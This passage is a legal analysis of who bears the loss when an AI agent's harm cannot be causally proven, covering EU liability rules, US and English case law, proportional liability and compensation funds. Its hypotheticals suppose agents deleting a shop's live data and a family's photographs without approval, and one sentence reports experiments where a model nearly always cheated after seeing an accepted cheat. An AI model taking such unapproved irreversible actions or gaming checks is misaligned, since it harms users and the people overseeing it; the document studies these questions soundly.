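The claimant must also show that the causal link is likely, a word the Directive does not define. The recitals contrast this requirement with national standards of proof, which often require a high degree of probability. The presumption could therefore make a large difference in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact. In Ireland, a claimant only has to show that a fact is more likely than not. If "likely" means the same thing, an Irish claimant who meets the condition has already proved the causal link, so the presumption adds little.

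Missing records can also fall outside these rules, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A developer that never stored its agent's random choices has no record of them to disclose. According to the recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems and do not apply until December 2027.

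A developer might even gain by hiding a log. If the log would prove the defect anyway, a presumption of defect leaves the developer no worse off, and hiding the log may also keep evidence on causation from the claimant. The Directive leaves any other penalties for refusing to disclose to national law, so the strength of Article 9 will depend partly on what national judges can do to a developer that ignores a disclosure order.

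### A shop and a family's photographs

B cannot use any of these presumptions, because the Directive compensates only natural persons and B is a company. If B's owner ran the shop as a sole trader, the presumptions would still not help, because the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Lost profit alone does not trigger liability. A only uses the agent, and would count as its manufacturer only if it had built or substantially modified it. B can still bring its claims in contract and negligence, where national law sets the rules on proof.

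A consumer could do better. Suppose a parent subscribes to a new agent that tidies cloud storage, and it deletes 3,000 family photographs. The photographs are private data, so the Directive covers their loss. The parent shows the court the subscription, the empty folder and a message from the agent that it has freed up space. This evidence should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure of the log.

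If the log shows that the agent deleted the only copies without asking, the parent can probably prove that the agent was defective. Losing files is a typical result of that defect, so the court presumes the causal link. The developer might try to rebut this presumption by proving that the storage provider would have erased the photographs that night anyway because the parent had not paid the bill. If national law requires the developer to prove the opposite, the unpaid bill alone would probably not be enough, since the parent might have paid after a final reminder.

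If the developer refuses to disclose the log, the court presumes a defect without knowing what the defect is. That makes it harder to judge whether the damage is typical of that defect. The court would probably have to use the defect the parent alleged.

Even a successful claim may be worth little. The parent could recover the fee for a data-recovery service, but if a free backup exists, there may be no financial loss. Compensation for the photographs' sentimental value depends on national law. If the parent is a photographer who used some of the pictures to advertise, the recitals exclude those pictures, even though the family used them too.

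The presumption also covers only the effects of a defect, not those of every action an agent takes. Suppose the parent told the agent to delete every file from before 2020, and the agent asked for confirmation before deleting them. The agent's action clearly destroyed the photographs, but the product may not have been defective.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. It covers products that enter the market or first go into service after 8 December, so the old rules will still apply to many agents already on sale. But a substantial modification can make an older agent count as a new product, and according to the recitals, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can qualify.

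As of 5 December, at least five of the 27 countries had adopted their laws. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Latvia's parliament adopted its law two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. The number may be higher, because Dutch and Slovak bills were already in parliament in August.

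Other countries are likely to be late. Sweden's parliament was due to vote on 25 November on a law proposed to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland's government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December. In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

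If a country misses the deadline, a consumer there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to read a new presumption into that law.

National laws may also differ, although the Directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals used less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to trigger in those countries. German courts will be able to order third parties to disclose evidence, which could help when several companies hold parts of an agent's record. But A&O Shearman notes that third parties can withhold their trade secrets, and that the court does not presume a defect if a third party fails to disclose. If a claimant needs records from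 the company behind an agent's language model and can argue that the model was a defective component, the claimant may therefore do better to sue that company as well.

### Proposals that would have reached businesses

B would have had more help from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims about AI, according to a recital to the Commission's product liability proposal (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The directive would have protected businesses as well as individuals.

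Its main presumption had three conditions. The claimant had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output or failure. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output or failure. For a system that was not high-risk, such as A's agent, the court would also have had to find that it was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove this causal link.

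That presumption would have covered only one of the two causal links B had to prove. If B proved that A carelessly let the agent delete volumes without approval, the court could have presumed that this carelessness led to the deletion. A would then have had to prove that a careful approver would have allowed the deletion. But B would still have had to prove that the deletion led to its loss, and the employee's ticket and the outage both concern that second link.

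The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Stanciuc (2026) describes the withdrawal in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission had already proposed a more direct rule for missing logs. It recommended that producers build logging into new technologies where the records would be important for establishing liability and the cost was proportionate. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever condition of liability the log would have proved. An operator that had to pay because the producer had left out logging could recover the money from the producer.

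Under this proposal, the presumption covers only what the missing evidence would have shown. If A had a duty to log what its agent saw and kept nothing, the court could presume that the agent saw B's name on the volume and deleted it anyway. But the log would not have covered the employee, so B would get no presumption about the ticket. The group separately suggested easing proof of causation in other cases, depending on factors such as how likely it was that the technology contributed to the harm and how well anyone could trace its operation afterwards.

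### Missing wage records and a missing lifeguard

Long before AI, American courts were shifting the burden of proof when evidence was missing. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), factory workers claimed wages for time spent walking to their workbenches and preparing for work. The company's time clocks did not show how long these tasks took. The Supreme Court held that workers who had proved they had done unpaid work needed only enough evidence to support a reasonable inference about how much. The employer then had to prove the exact amount or show that the inference was unreasonable. If it could do neither, the court could award an approximate sum. Employers had a legal duty to keep these records, and the Court did not want them to benefit from failing to do so.

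Congress soon limited pay for walking time, but courts kept the rule on proof. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), Tyson had not recorded how long each worker at a meat-processing plant took to put on and take off protective gear, so the Supreme Court let the workers use average times from 744 video observations.

By analogy, if the deletion destroyed B's order history, B could estimate its sales from bank statements, and A would have to prove a lower figure. However, *Mt. Clemens* is a rule for wage claims, and it eases proof of the amount only after the workers have proved that they did unpaid work. It would not help B prove that its data would otherwise have survived.

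*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) went further. A man and his five-year-old son drowned in a hotel pool in California, and nobody saw how. The hotel had neither a lifeguard nor a sign warning that there was none, though the law required one or the other. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard might have saved them and would have been a witness, so the hotel's carelessness had both increased the danger and removed the best evidence.

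The hotel also argued that it could have obeyed the law by putting up a sign, which would probably have saved nobody. This was an argument about the baseline, since it replaced the hotel's actual conduct with the cheapest lawful alternative. The court rejected it because a hotel that had taken neither lawful option should not benefit from a sign it never put up.

*Haft* is the closest parallel to B's case. If A had required approval for deletions, someone would have reviewed the agent's request and left a record of what they found and decided. That record might have shown whether the employee with the ticket would have noticed B's orders. A court that followed *Haft* could therefore make A prove that the employee would have destroyed the data. Later California decisions treat *Haft* as an exception for cases where the defendant's carelessness was probably a substantial cause of the harm and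 made causation practically impossible to prove. A could reply that B can still question the employee, which nobody could do with the two people who drowned in *Haft*.

### When a party loses the log

In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. B should therefore write to A on the day of the deletion, name the records it needs, and ask A to stop deleting logs automatically. If the agent's random choices were generated on the developer's servers, B should write to the developer too, although a company outside the lawsuit may have no duty to keep anything without a subpoena or contract.

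Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic records that a party should have preserved are lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures that go no further than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting B present evidence about the missing log.

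The court or jury can draw an adverse inference, presuming that the lost record would have hurt the party that lost it, only if the judge finds that the party intended to keep the other side from using the record. The judge can then also decide the whole lawsuit against that party. If A's system automatically erased the log after 30 days because nobody remembered to stop it, A would have been careless, but B would not get an adverse inference under Rule 37(e). If a manager erased the log after reading B's letter, B probably would.

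The rule does not apply to records that never existed. If A's agent never saved the numbers behind its random choices, A has not lost them, even if they would have been useful for a replay. An adverse inference also has to concern what the missing record would have shown. The jury could presume that an erased log showed the agent ignoring a warning, but that would be little evidence of whether the outage would have closed the shop on day two.

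English judges have more freedom. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a case about a seafarer's hearing loss, the employer had failed to measure noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain risks having the court decide the facts against it. *Keefe* therefore covers records that never existed if the defendant had a duty to make them. B would have to show that careful use of an agent includes keeping a log.

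### California's AB 316 and the bills in Congress

California's ban on the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously comes from a bill called AB 316 and took effect in January 2026. It does not create a presumption or move the burden of proof. In B's case, most of A's arguments would survive:

| A's argument | Can A still use it? |
|---|---|
| The agent made its own decision, so A is not responsible | No |
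| The employee would have deleted the volume that afternoon | Yes |
| The outage would have closed the shop on day two | Yes |
| A careful approver would have let the deletion through | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete live data | Yes |
| The cloud provider should have kept a recoverable copy | Yes, to share the blame |

The law prohibits A from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but A may still argue that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, in that it was too surprising for a careful firm to guard against. The two arguments are similar, and courts will have to distinguish them.

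Bills in the US Congress mainly concern who is liable. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Neither that article nor the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions a change to the burden of proof. The bill is still a discussion draft, so its sponsors could add one.

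Liability for unintended actions could spare a claimant from proving that the developer was careless, but without a separate rule on causation, the developer could still argue that the harm would have happened anyway. B might benefit from suing the developer instead of A, but it would still have to answer the evidence in the ticket. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

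### Presumptions that nobody can rebut

Europe is again debating how far to help claimants. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a big mistake. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to phone charger makers, who have to pay for the damage if a charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, as Stanciuc reports. But the AI Act does not set out who has to prove causation in a claim for compensation, so it does not replace the withdrawn proposal.

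Consumer groups wanted more than either EU proposal offered. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argued that consumers should have to prove only their damage and the involvement of an AI system, because they cannot see how the system works. Industry groups replied that easier presumptions would in effect reverse the burden of proof and would encourage weak claims.

Companies also object that a presumption nobody can rebut amounts to strict liability. They are right about a presumption of fault, since a firm that can never prove it was careful has to pay whether or not it was. An unrebuttable presumption of causation goes beyond strict liability, because even a strictly liable manufacturer pays only for harm that its product caused. Suppose 100 firms face similar claims, the agent's action caused the loss in 40 of them, and no evidence can show which 40. All 40 victims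 lose under the ordinary rule, while an unrebuttable presumption makes the other 60 firms pay for losses that would have happened anyway.

This objection is strongest when the defendant could never have obtained the missing evidence. The developer of the photo agent, for example, may have no way to find out whether the parent would have paid the storage bill. The objection is much weaker when the defendant could have kept the evidence and chose not to, as when A switched off a log to save money or a developer retired a model after learning of a claim.

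The argument also depends on which fact the court presumes. A can call the employee as a witness and produce earlier tickets, so it has a realistic chance of rebutting a presumption that the data would have survived. The cloud provider holds the outage records, and B can ask for them as easily as A can, so there is little reason to presume anything about day two.

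## Who bears the loss when the answer cannot be known

Suppose A kept every log, the employee with the ticket gave evidence, and good experts replayed the agent. The court may still be unable to say whether the employee would have spared B's data. Suppose it puts the chance that he would have at 40 percent, and accepts that B lost 9,000 euros if the agent made the difference. Under the ordinary all-or-nothing rule, B gets nothing. At 60 percent, B would get the full 9,000 euros. Under proportional liability, the court multiplies the loss by the probability, so B would get 3,600 euros at 40 percent and 5,400 euros at 60 percent.

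The agent either cost B 9,000 euros or cost it nothing, so an award of 3,600 euros must be wrong. The all-or-nothing rule is right more often than not. In 100 claims like B's, each with a 40 percent chance that the agent caused the loss, it awards nothing and leaves 40 victims 9,000 euros short, for a total error of 360,000 euros. Under proportional liability, those 40 victims each receive 5,400 euros too little and defendants overpay each of the other 60 claimants by 3,600 euros, for a total error of 432,000 euros. The legal scholar David Kaye defended the more-likely-than-not standard on this ground in 1982. But under the all-or-nothing rule, victims bear all of the error in these 100 cases, because the defendants pay nothing for 360,000 euros of harm.

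Moving the burden of proof to A would not change either result. If the court finds a 40 percent chance that the employee would not have destroyed the data, A would meet that burden, because the chance that the employee would have destroyed it anyway is 60 percent. To recover, B would then need a different standard of proof, a different measure of damages or an exception to the but-for test.

### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

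In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail in California both fired carelessly in the direction of a third. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each shooter was 50 percent likely to have caused the injury, so under the ordinary rule the injured man would have lost against both. The California Supreme Court made each shooter prove that he had not caused the injury. If neither could, both were liable for the full damages.

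In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and Sindell could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The same court refused to apply *Summers*, because the company responsible might not be among the few she had sued. It held instead that if she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. Over many such claims, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

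Neither rule helps B with the ticket. In both cases, the claimant argued that someone in a group of wrongdoers had caused the harm, and the doubt was about which one. In B's case, A's agent is known to have deleted the volume, and the doubt is about what would have happened if it hadn't.

### *Fairchild* and increased risk

The best-known English exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Scientists could not identify which exposure had triggered it. The House of Lords held that a worker need only show that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

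In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer liable only in proportion to the risk it had added. HFW recounts that Parliament almost immediately reversed this, but only for mesothelioma, so the *Fairchild* exception can help defendants in cases about other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a lung cancer case in the Court of Appeal, the defendants wanted the exception to apply. It limited their liability to £61,600, about 35 percent of the full damages.

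Even a small increase in risk can be enough for liability. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that a single employer is liable only if it at least doubled the risk. In one of the two claims before the court, the employer had raised the risk by 18 percent.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks this approach could extend to AI. According to Deka Chambers, the Taskforce's July 2026 statement suggests that a court might treat causation differently if an AI system's autonomous or "black box" nature makes it scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened. The missing label in the replay example could be such a case if nobody kept the agent's random numbers. The missing label raised the chance of deletion from 60 to 70 percent, a relative increase of about 17 percent, which is almost the same as in *Sienkiewicz*. Under the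 mesothelioma rule, A would owe the full 9,000 euros for an omission that may have mattered in only one such deletion in seven. Under *Barker*, A would owe about 1,290 euros.

The ticket fits *Fairchild* less well. In *Fairchild*, each employer's asbestos reached the workers' lungs, but here the employee never touched the volume. The obstacle here is also a lack of evidence about one person rather than a limit of science. If such a lack of evidence were enough, the exception would cover almost every claim that depends on what somebody would have done.

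English judges have had the same worry. In *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State* (Davison, 2026), the families of care home residents who died of Covid-19 brought 23 claims, most of them for less than £10,000. They argued that government guidance had let infectious people into the homes without isolation. They could not prove where any resident had caught the virus, so they relied on *Fairchild* and on a second exception, material contribution. The High Court rejected both arguments. Murray and Crawford report in *Material Contribution, in fact… where do we stand?* that the judge was concerned the claims would bring infectious diseases in general within *Fairchild* without its safeguards.

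The Scottish advocates Murray and Crawford seem to go too far in concluding that nobody can now extend the *Fairchild* exception by analogy. *Heneghan* had already extended it to lung cancer, and a first-instance ruling like *Rehman* does not bind higher courts. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that courts have never applied the exception outside personal injury, so a shop claiming lost profit cannot assume they would apply it to its claim.

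### Material contribution to damage

The second exception is for causes that add up. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed lung disease from silica dust. The employer should have extracted the dust from some of the machines, but nobody could have prevented the dust from others. The employer was liable because the dust it should have extracted had made a material contribution to the disease. *Material contribution* (Holt, 2026) explains that the contribution only has to be more than negligible.

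If the harm cannot be divided, the defendant pays for all of it. ICLR reports that the Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Holmes v Poeton*, a worker's claim that a workplace chemical had caused Parkinson's disease. The worker still lost, because the evidence showed only that the chemical was a risk factor for the disease.

The causes must also combine to produce the harm. The Law Society of Ireland's *Untangling the threads* describes *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, in which a premature baby lost his sight after a hospital carelessly gave him too much oxygen. Several unrelated conditions could have caused the blindness instead, and the claim failed because nobody could show that oxygen was the most likely cause. B has the same difficulty because the employee's deletion was an alternative to the agent's and did not contribute to it.

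*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. As summarised, this example may not need an exception to the but-for test. If the limit is 100 units and each plant discharges 60, removing either one keeps the river below the limit, so both pass the test. But if three plants discharge 60 units each, any two are enough to exceed the limit and none is necessary. Without an exception, all three could escape liability. In 1866, a Scottish court refused to let six paper mills on the River Esk escape liability by each blaming the other five.

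Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's view that there is "no reason in principle" against using this approach for AI, and that the Supreme Court recently endorsed it as a general principle. Mills & Reeve also mentions the endorsement, but neither firm names the decision. The closest match is probably *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), which concerned businesses insured against closures caused by local cases of Covid-19. The insurers argued that cases elsewhere would have closed the businesses anyway. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. It compared the cases to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. Each person's push is a cause, even though none is necessary or sufficient by itself.

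*Arch* concerned the meaning of insurance contracts, so applying it to a negligence claim about AI would extend it. The principle's scope is also unsettled. Deka Chambers reports that the Taskforce limits it to cases with several wrongdoers, but *Bonnington* involved only one wrongdoer, and the rest of the dust was nobody's fault.

### Loss of a chance

A claimant can also argue that the defendant took away a chance and should pay the value of that chance. English courts reject this argument in most medical cases. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy fell from a tree and a hospital took five days to diagnose his injured hip. He developed a permanent disability, which prompt treatment would have had a 25 percent chance of preventing. The trial judge awarded him 25 percent of the damages for the disability, but the House of Lords awarded nothing for it, because the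 fall had probably made it inevitable.

Some American states are more generous to plaintiffs. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer when he still had a 37.5 percent chance of survival. The highest court in Massachusetts approved an award of 37.5 percent of the full damages.

English law awards a share of a financial loss when the loss depends on what a third party would have done. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors failed to warn a company about a gap in a contract to buy a business. The company had to prove that it would probably have asked the seller for better terms. It then had to prove only a real chance that the seller would have agreed, even if agreement was not probable, and its damages would depend on the size of that chance.

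This is the most promising English route for B at 40 percent, because B's loss is financial and depends on another person's choice. It would give B 3,600 euros. A could reply that its own employee is not a third party, and that B is complaining of destroyed data, not a lost opportunity. At 60 percent, the same approach would reduce B's award from 9,000 euros to 5,400.

### A group of agents from different developers

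Suppose A gave the clean-up to agents from five developers, and one of them deleted B's volume, but the shared log does not show which. If A was careless, B can simply sue A. But if A was careful or has gone bankrupt, B needs a claim against the developers. Leaving the ticket aside for now, the rules give these results:

| Rule | What B recovers from the developers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
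| Ordinary all-or-nothing rule | Nothing | Each developer has only a 20 percent chance of being responsible |
| *Summers* | 9,000 euros, from any of them | All five must have been careless |
| *Sindell* | A share from each, based on sales | The agents are not identical |
| *Fairchild* with *Barker* | A share from each, based on the risk it added | No court has used it for lost profit |
| Material contribution | Nothing | Only one agent did any damage |
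| Loss of a chance | Nothing | The doubt is about who acted |

Shifting the burden under *Summers* works only if the court requires each developer to prove with specific evidence that its agent did not cause the loss. Each of the five developers can truthfully say there is an 80 percent chance that its agent was not the cause. If that were enough to discharge the burden, all five would escape liability. *Summers* also does not apply if only one agent was faulty, because the other four developers did nothing wrong.

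*Sindell* depends on every company's product being equally dangerous, which is rarely true of agents. In Vaid's experiments, one company's model nearly always cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, while another company's never did. Suppose for simplicity that there are three developers, with different market shares and different rates of wrongful deletion:

| Developer | Market share | Wrongful deletions per 1,000 runs | Payment by market share | Payment by risk |
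|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 1 | 4,500 euros | 1,450 euros |
| Y | 30% | 2 | 2,700 euros | 1,740 euros |
| Z | 20% | 10 | 1,800 euros | 5,810 euros |

The court calculates the last column by multiplying each market share by the agent's deletion rate, then dividing the loss in proportion to the results. Dividing the loss by market share alone would make X pay the most because its agent is popular, even though the agent is fairly safe. Dividing it by risk is fairer, but someone has to measure the deletion rates, for example by replaying each agent many times in the same situation.

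Material contribution suits a different kind of accident. If three agents each send B's website 60 requests a second, and the website fails at 100, any two are enough to bring it down. This case resembles that of the three waste plants, and a court could hold every careless developer liable even though no single agent was necessary for the failure.

Srinivasan wants legislators to decide in advance who bears the loss when agents choose one another without a person's approval. The options are to make every developer liable for the whole loss, to divide the loss according to fault, or to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would give the claimant an obvious company to sue. But the coordinating agent may have made a sensible request that another agent carried out badly. The coordinating agent's developer therefore needs a realistic chance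 to rebut the presumption, which requires access to the other agents' records.

The European Commission's 2019 expert group proposed a narrower rule. If companies cooperate under a contract to supply parts of one technological unit, and the victim can prove that one part caused the damage but not which, all the companies would be liable for the whole loss. This would cover agents sold as a package, but probably not agents that first interacted during the task.

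None of these rules removes the doubt about the ticket. If there is still only a 40 percent chance that the employee would have spared the data, there is only a 40 percent chance that the five agents together made a difference. A court that made liability fully proportional would award 3,600 euros, or 720 from each of the five developers.

### Doubt about the amount

American courts are much more forgiving once a claimant has proved some loss. In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co.* (1931), three manufacturers had conspired to drive a new competitor out of business by cutting prices. They objected that nobody could know what the competitor would have earned at normal prices. The Supreme Court said that uncertainty about whether the wrong caused any damage defeats a claim, but uncertainty about the amount does not.

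In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), distributors and rival cinemas had conspired to keep new films from a Chicago cinema. Its owners compared its profits with those of a similar cinema that did get new films, and with its own earlier profits. The Supreme Court held that this evidence could support a reasonable estimate of the loss, though damages could not rest on a guess. The conspirators had to bear the risk of the uncertainty because they had made a better comparison impossible.

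These cases help B recover for its lost orders. If the experts disagree over whether B would have taken 90 or 100 orders a day, a court can choose a reasonable figure, and A cannot avoid liability just because the exact number is unknowable. The cases do not help with the ticket, because there the doubt is about whether the agent caused any loss.

B must first show that the agent probably cost it at least some sales. B's lawyer might try to avoid this by arguing that the loss was somewhere between zero and 9,000 euros, so that the ticket affects only the amount. But every dispute about causation can be described that way. If courts accepted this argument, the distinction in *Story Parchment* would disappear and claimants would never have to prove causation.

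The distinction is still somewhat arbitrary. The same doubt about the employee costs B everything if it concerns the whole loss, but would cost B little if the agent had certainly caused one lost order and the ticket affected only the rest.

### Incentives

Shavell's *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985) asks which rule makes firms take the right amount of care. A firm has the right incentive if it expects to pay for the harm it causes, no more and no less. Here is what defendants would pay over 100 claims like B's:

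| Chance that the agent made the difference | Harm caused by the agents | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 360,000 euros | 0 | 360,000 euros |
| 60 percent | 540,000 euros | 900,000 euros | 540,000 euros |

Suppose an approval step for deletions would prevent all of this harm and cost 300,000 euros. The step would be worth having in both cases, but at 40 percent the all-or-nothing rule gives firms no reason to pay for it. If it cost 700,000 euros, it would not be worth having in either case, but at 60 percent firms might buy it to avoid paying 900,000.

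The problem at 40 percent is the more serious one in negligence. A firm that takes reasonable care is not liable, so it has little reason to take excessive care if courts judge carefulness accurately. But if the probability that the agent caused the loss is always just below 50 percent for a whole type of agent, careless firms never pay damages. That could easily happen with agents that do the same work as error-prone employees, because the defendant can always argue that a person would have made the same mistake.

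Proportional liability has drawbacks too. A claim with a 10 percent chance would become worth 900 euros, so many more people would sue. Courts would also have to state an exact probability in every case, but evidence such as a replay often supports only a range. If the range is 14 to 57 percent, B's award could be anywhere from about 1,290 to 5,140 euros.

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Kaplow questions the 50 percent threshold and argues that lawmakers should set the required strength of evidence by its effects on behaviour. A lower threshold deters more harmful conduct but also discourages more useful conduct. Suppose lowering the threshold to 40 percent prevented 20 deletions that would each have cost 9,000 euros, but also led 30 firms to give up a useful agent. If each agent was worth 4,000 euros to its firm, society gains 180,000 euros and loses 120,000, so the lower threshold is better.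 If each was worth 7,000 euros, the loss is 210,000 euros and the threshold should stay at 50 percent.

A judge in a single case cannot measure these effects, so Kaplow's approach is more useful to a legislature. It could justify a low threshold for claims about a narrow, cheap precaution, such as requiring approval before an irreversible deletion, because few firms would stop using agents to avoid that requirement. It gives less support to a low threshold for every claim against the developer of a general-purpose model.

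### Damage to the evidence

Porat and Stein, in *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001), propose that courts treat the loss of evidence as a kind of damage. If a defendant's wrongdoing makes it harder for the claimant to prove a case, the defendant should be liable for that damage too. A court could shift the burden of proof, which resembles the presumptions for missing records, or award compensation for the lost evidence.

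Suppose A carelessly failed to keep a record that would have shown whether the employee was about to spare the volume. At the time, there was a 40 percent chance that B would have won its claim of 9,000 euros with the record, so the record was worth 3,600 euros to B. A pays the same amount as under a proportional award, but pays it for depriving B of evidence, which A certainly did.

The theory needs a limit, because every harmful act destroys some evidence of what would have happened without it. If the agent had not deleted the volume that morning, the employee's actions that afternoon would have settled the question. If losing that evidence counted as evidential damage, B and nearly every other claimant would always recover something. A court should therefore require a separate failure, such as neglecting to keep a log. If A kept everything a careful firm would keep and the doubt remains,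 as in this section's example, B recovers nothing under the theory.

### Paying for harm one may not have caused

Corrective justice is the idea that private law exists to make a wrongdoer repair the wrong done to a particular victim. Ernest Weinrib defends this view in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) and treats the link between the two parties as the reason this defendant has to pay this claimant. If the employee would have destroyed the data anyway, A's carelessness did B no harm, and an award of 3,600 euros looks more like a fine that happens to go to B.

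The ordinary rule, the balance of probabilities, can also make a defendant pay for damage it did not cause, as Lord Phillips accepted in *Sienkiewicz* in a passage that Davison quotes in *Rehman*. At a probability of 60 percent, A pays B in full although there is a 40 percent chance that it owes nothing. But the ordinary rule at least requires the court to find that the defendant caused the harm, whereas proportional liability makes the defendant pay even when the court thinks it probably did not.

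One reply to the corrective-justice objection is to treat the increased risk as the harm, as the House of Lords did in *Barker*. But then A's other customers should also be able to claim, because A put their data at risk too, and few people think they should when nothing happened to them. The objection is therefore a good reason to make proportional liability an exception. It is weaker in a case like *Sindell*, where the defendants as a group certainly caused the harm and the only doubt is how to divide responsibility among them.

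### Claimant, deployer, developer or fund

Under the ordinary rule, the claimant bears the uncertainty. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce starts from a similar position, that whoever suffers a loss bears it unless there is fault or a strict-liability statute applies. B could protect itself with backups or business-interruption insurance. But B cannot control A's agent, and at 40 percent only A's contract and reputation would give A a financial reason to do so.

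The deployer, A, is best placed to reduce the uncertainty about the ticket. It decides what the agent may delete, whether a person has to approve a deletion, and how its employees check old tickets. If A had to pay whenever the employee's behaviour remained unclear, it would have a reason to record why each ticket was open and who had looked inside the volume. A would sometimes pay for losses that would have happened anyway, but it could pass some of that cost on to its customers.

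The developer knows more about how often its agent deletes live data, but nothing about A's employee. The Taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That view concerns responsibility for the agent's choices and does not make the developer a good insurer against what A's staff might have done. A developer that had to pay whenever the staff's conduct was in doubt would raise its price for every customer, including firms with careful employees. It makes more sense for the developer to bear the loss when the doubt comes from its own system, for instance because its servers discarded the random numbers.

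Insurance or a compensation fund can avoid the question. In the United States, a fund pays people who suffer certain injuries within a set time after a vaccination. It presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves another cause. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. In Britain, a levy on insurers has funded a scheme since 2014 for people with mesothelioma who cannot trace their employer or its insurer.

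A similar fund for AI agents could pay B 9,000 euros after checking only that an agent had deleted the data and that the shop had closed. Over 100 such claims it would pay 900,000 euros, but if the agents made the difference in only 40 percent of them, just 360,000 euros of that would compensate for losses the agents caused. Suing over the same claims, however, would cost 1 million euros before any compensation if each side spent 5,000 euros on experts per claim. Spread over 100,000 deployed agents, the fund would cost 9 euros per agent.

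A flat levy gives A no reason to be careful, since it pays the same 9 euros whatever its agent does. The fund could charge more to firms whose agents cause more claims, or recover its money from careless firms. But if the fund sues A for what it paid B, A can cite the ticket again, and the fund then has to prove what the employee would have done.

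## How regulators can avoid the question or settle it in advance

A regulator can often act without knowing what A's employee would have done with the ticket. It can fine A for letting an agent delete data without approval, even if the data would have been gone by evening anyway, and it can order A to change its practices. If it wants A to pay for the harm, it can decide before any accident what will be assumed to have happened without the agent's action.

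### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

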